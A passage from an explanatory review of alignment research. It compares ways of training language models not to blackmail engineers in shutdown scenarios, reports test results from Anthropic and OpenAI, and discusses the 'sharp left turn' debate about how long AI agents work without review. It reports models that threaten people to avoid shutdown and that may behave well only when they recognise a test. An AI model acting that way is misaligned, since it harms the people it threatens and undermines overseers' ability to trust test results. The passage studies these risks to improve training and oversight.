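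The two approaches differed more clearly outside the original tests. In a broader automated audit, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had also used the similar dilemmas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it removes the symptom that would have revealed the problem. A better world model includes a model of tests and overseers, so good behaviour in a test may be weaker evidence of how a more capable agent will behave elsewhere.

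The reasons themselves may not have made the difference. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without the rewriting, misaligned behaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Better responses usually contain better reasons, but they may also be better in other ways, and the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of those other improvements.

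Stated reasons would plausibly help, though, because many rules can fit the same examples. Examples in which a model declines to blackmail an engineer fit "do not threaten people in emails", but they also fit "do nothing dramatic when an email mentions a shutdown". A stated reason rules out most such rules, as the randomly placed coins ruled out running to the right. Anthropic tested this idea with harmless preferences about cheese. Two models read documents explaining the same preferences, one by a wish for affordable products and the other by pro-American values. Both then received identical training on which cheeses to prefer. Each model applied the value it had read about to new questions.

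Teaching principles through documents does not always work. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and that improvements of this kind survived later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that a similar method affected behaviour only in tests that resembled the documents. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, a model that had read about well-behaved AI systems scored about the same as one that had read about badly behaved ones. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so it is unclear which difference explains their different results.

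Rewarding good behaviour in realistic settings looks more promising. In other experiments, OpenAI found that this could make models more robustly aligned. This fits the lesson from CoinRun that training should vary in the same ways as real use.

The evidence doesn't support the strongest form of either argument. Learned constraints can carry over to quite different situations, as the advice data show, so Soares's view that they fail by default is too sweeping for present systems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". But the improvement came from changes to the training data. The models already knew enough about ethics to write the responses that taught them to behave better, but that knowledge alone had not made them do so. Soares could reply that his prediction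 concerns much more capable systems, and he wrote in 2022 that good results on moral questions would not change his mind.

### How long an agent works without correction

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* traces much of the dispute to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems. Millidge's argument is most convincing when people review each new kind of action, because they can give feedback on it before it becomes common. Soares imagines a system that works alone for a long time. It comes up with ideas, selects those that work and builds on them, which gives it options that did not exist when people trained it.

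Such a system changes its own situation by making discoveries. In any field, it can find out by experiment whether a new method works, but not whether people would approve. The review compares the system's designers to someone who designed human beings 100,000 years ago, gave them a taste for sugar because it led them to ripe fruit, and came back to find them eating ice cream. Their taste had not changed, but they had used their knowledge to create a world in which it led to different behaviour.

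The time between reviews affects how long the delivery robot uses harmful manoeuvres. Suppose it discovers one new time-saving manoeuvre a day, and its learned constraint wrongly permits one in 50. That makes about seven harmful manoeuvres a year. If people review its behaviour every week and remove the harmful ones, each stays in use for three and a half days on average, or about 26 days in total across all of them. If they review it once a year, the total is about 1,330 days.

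With a better world model, the robot might discover two manoeuvres a day. If its constraint is no better than before, people have to check it twice as often to keep the harm at the same level. They also have to recognise each harmful manoeuvre, which becomes harder as the robot learns things about the street that they don't know. The review expresses doubt that people will keep up, partly because a company that lets its systems work unsupervised can get more done.
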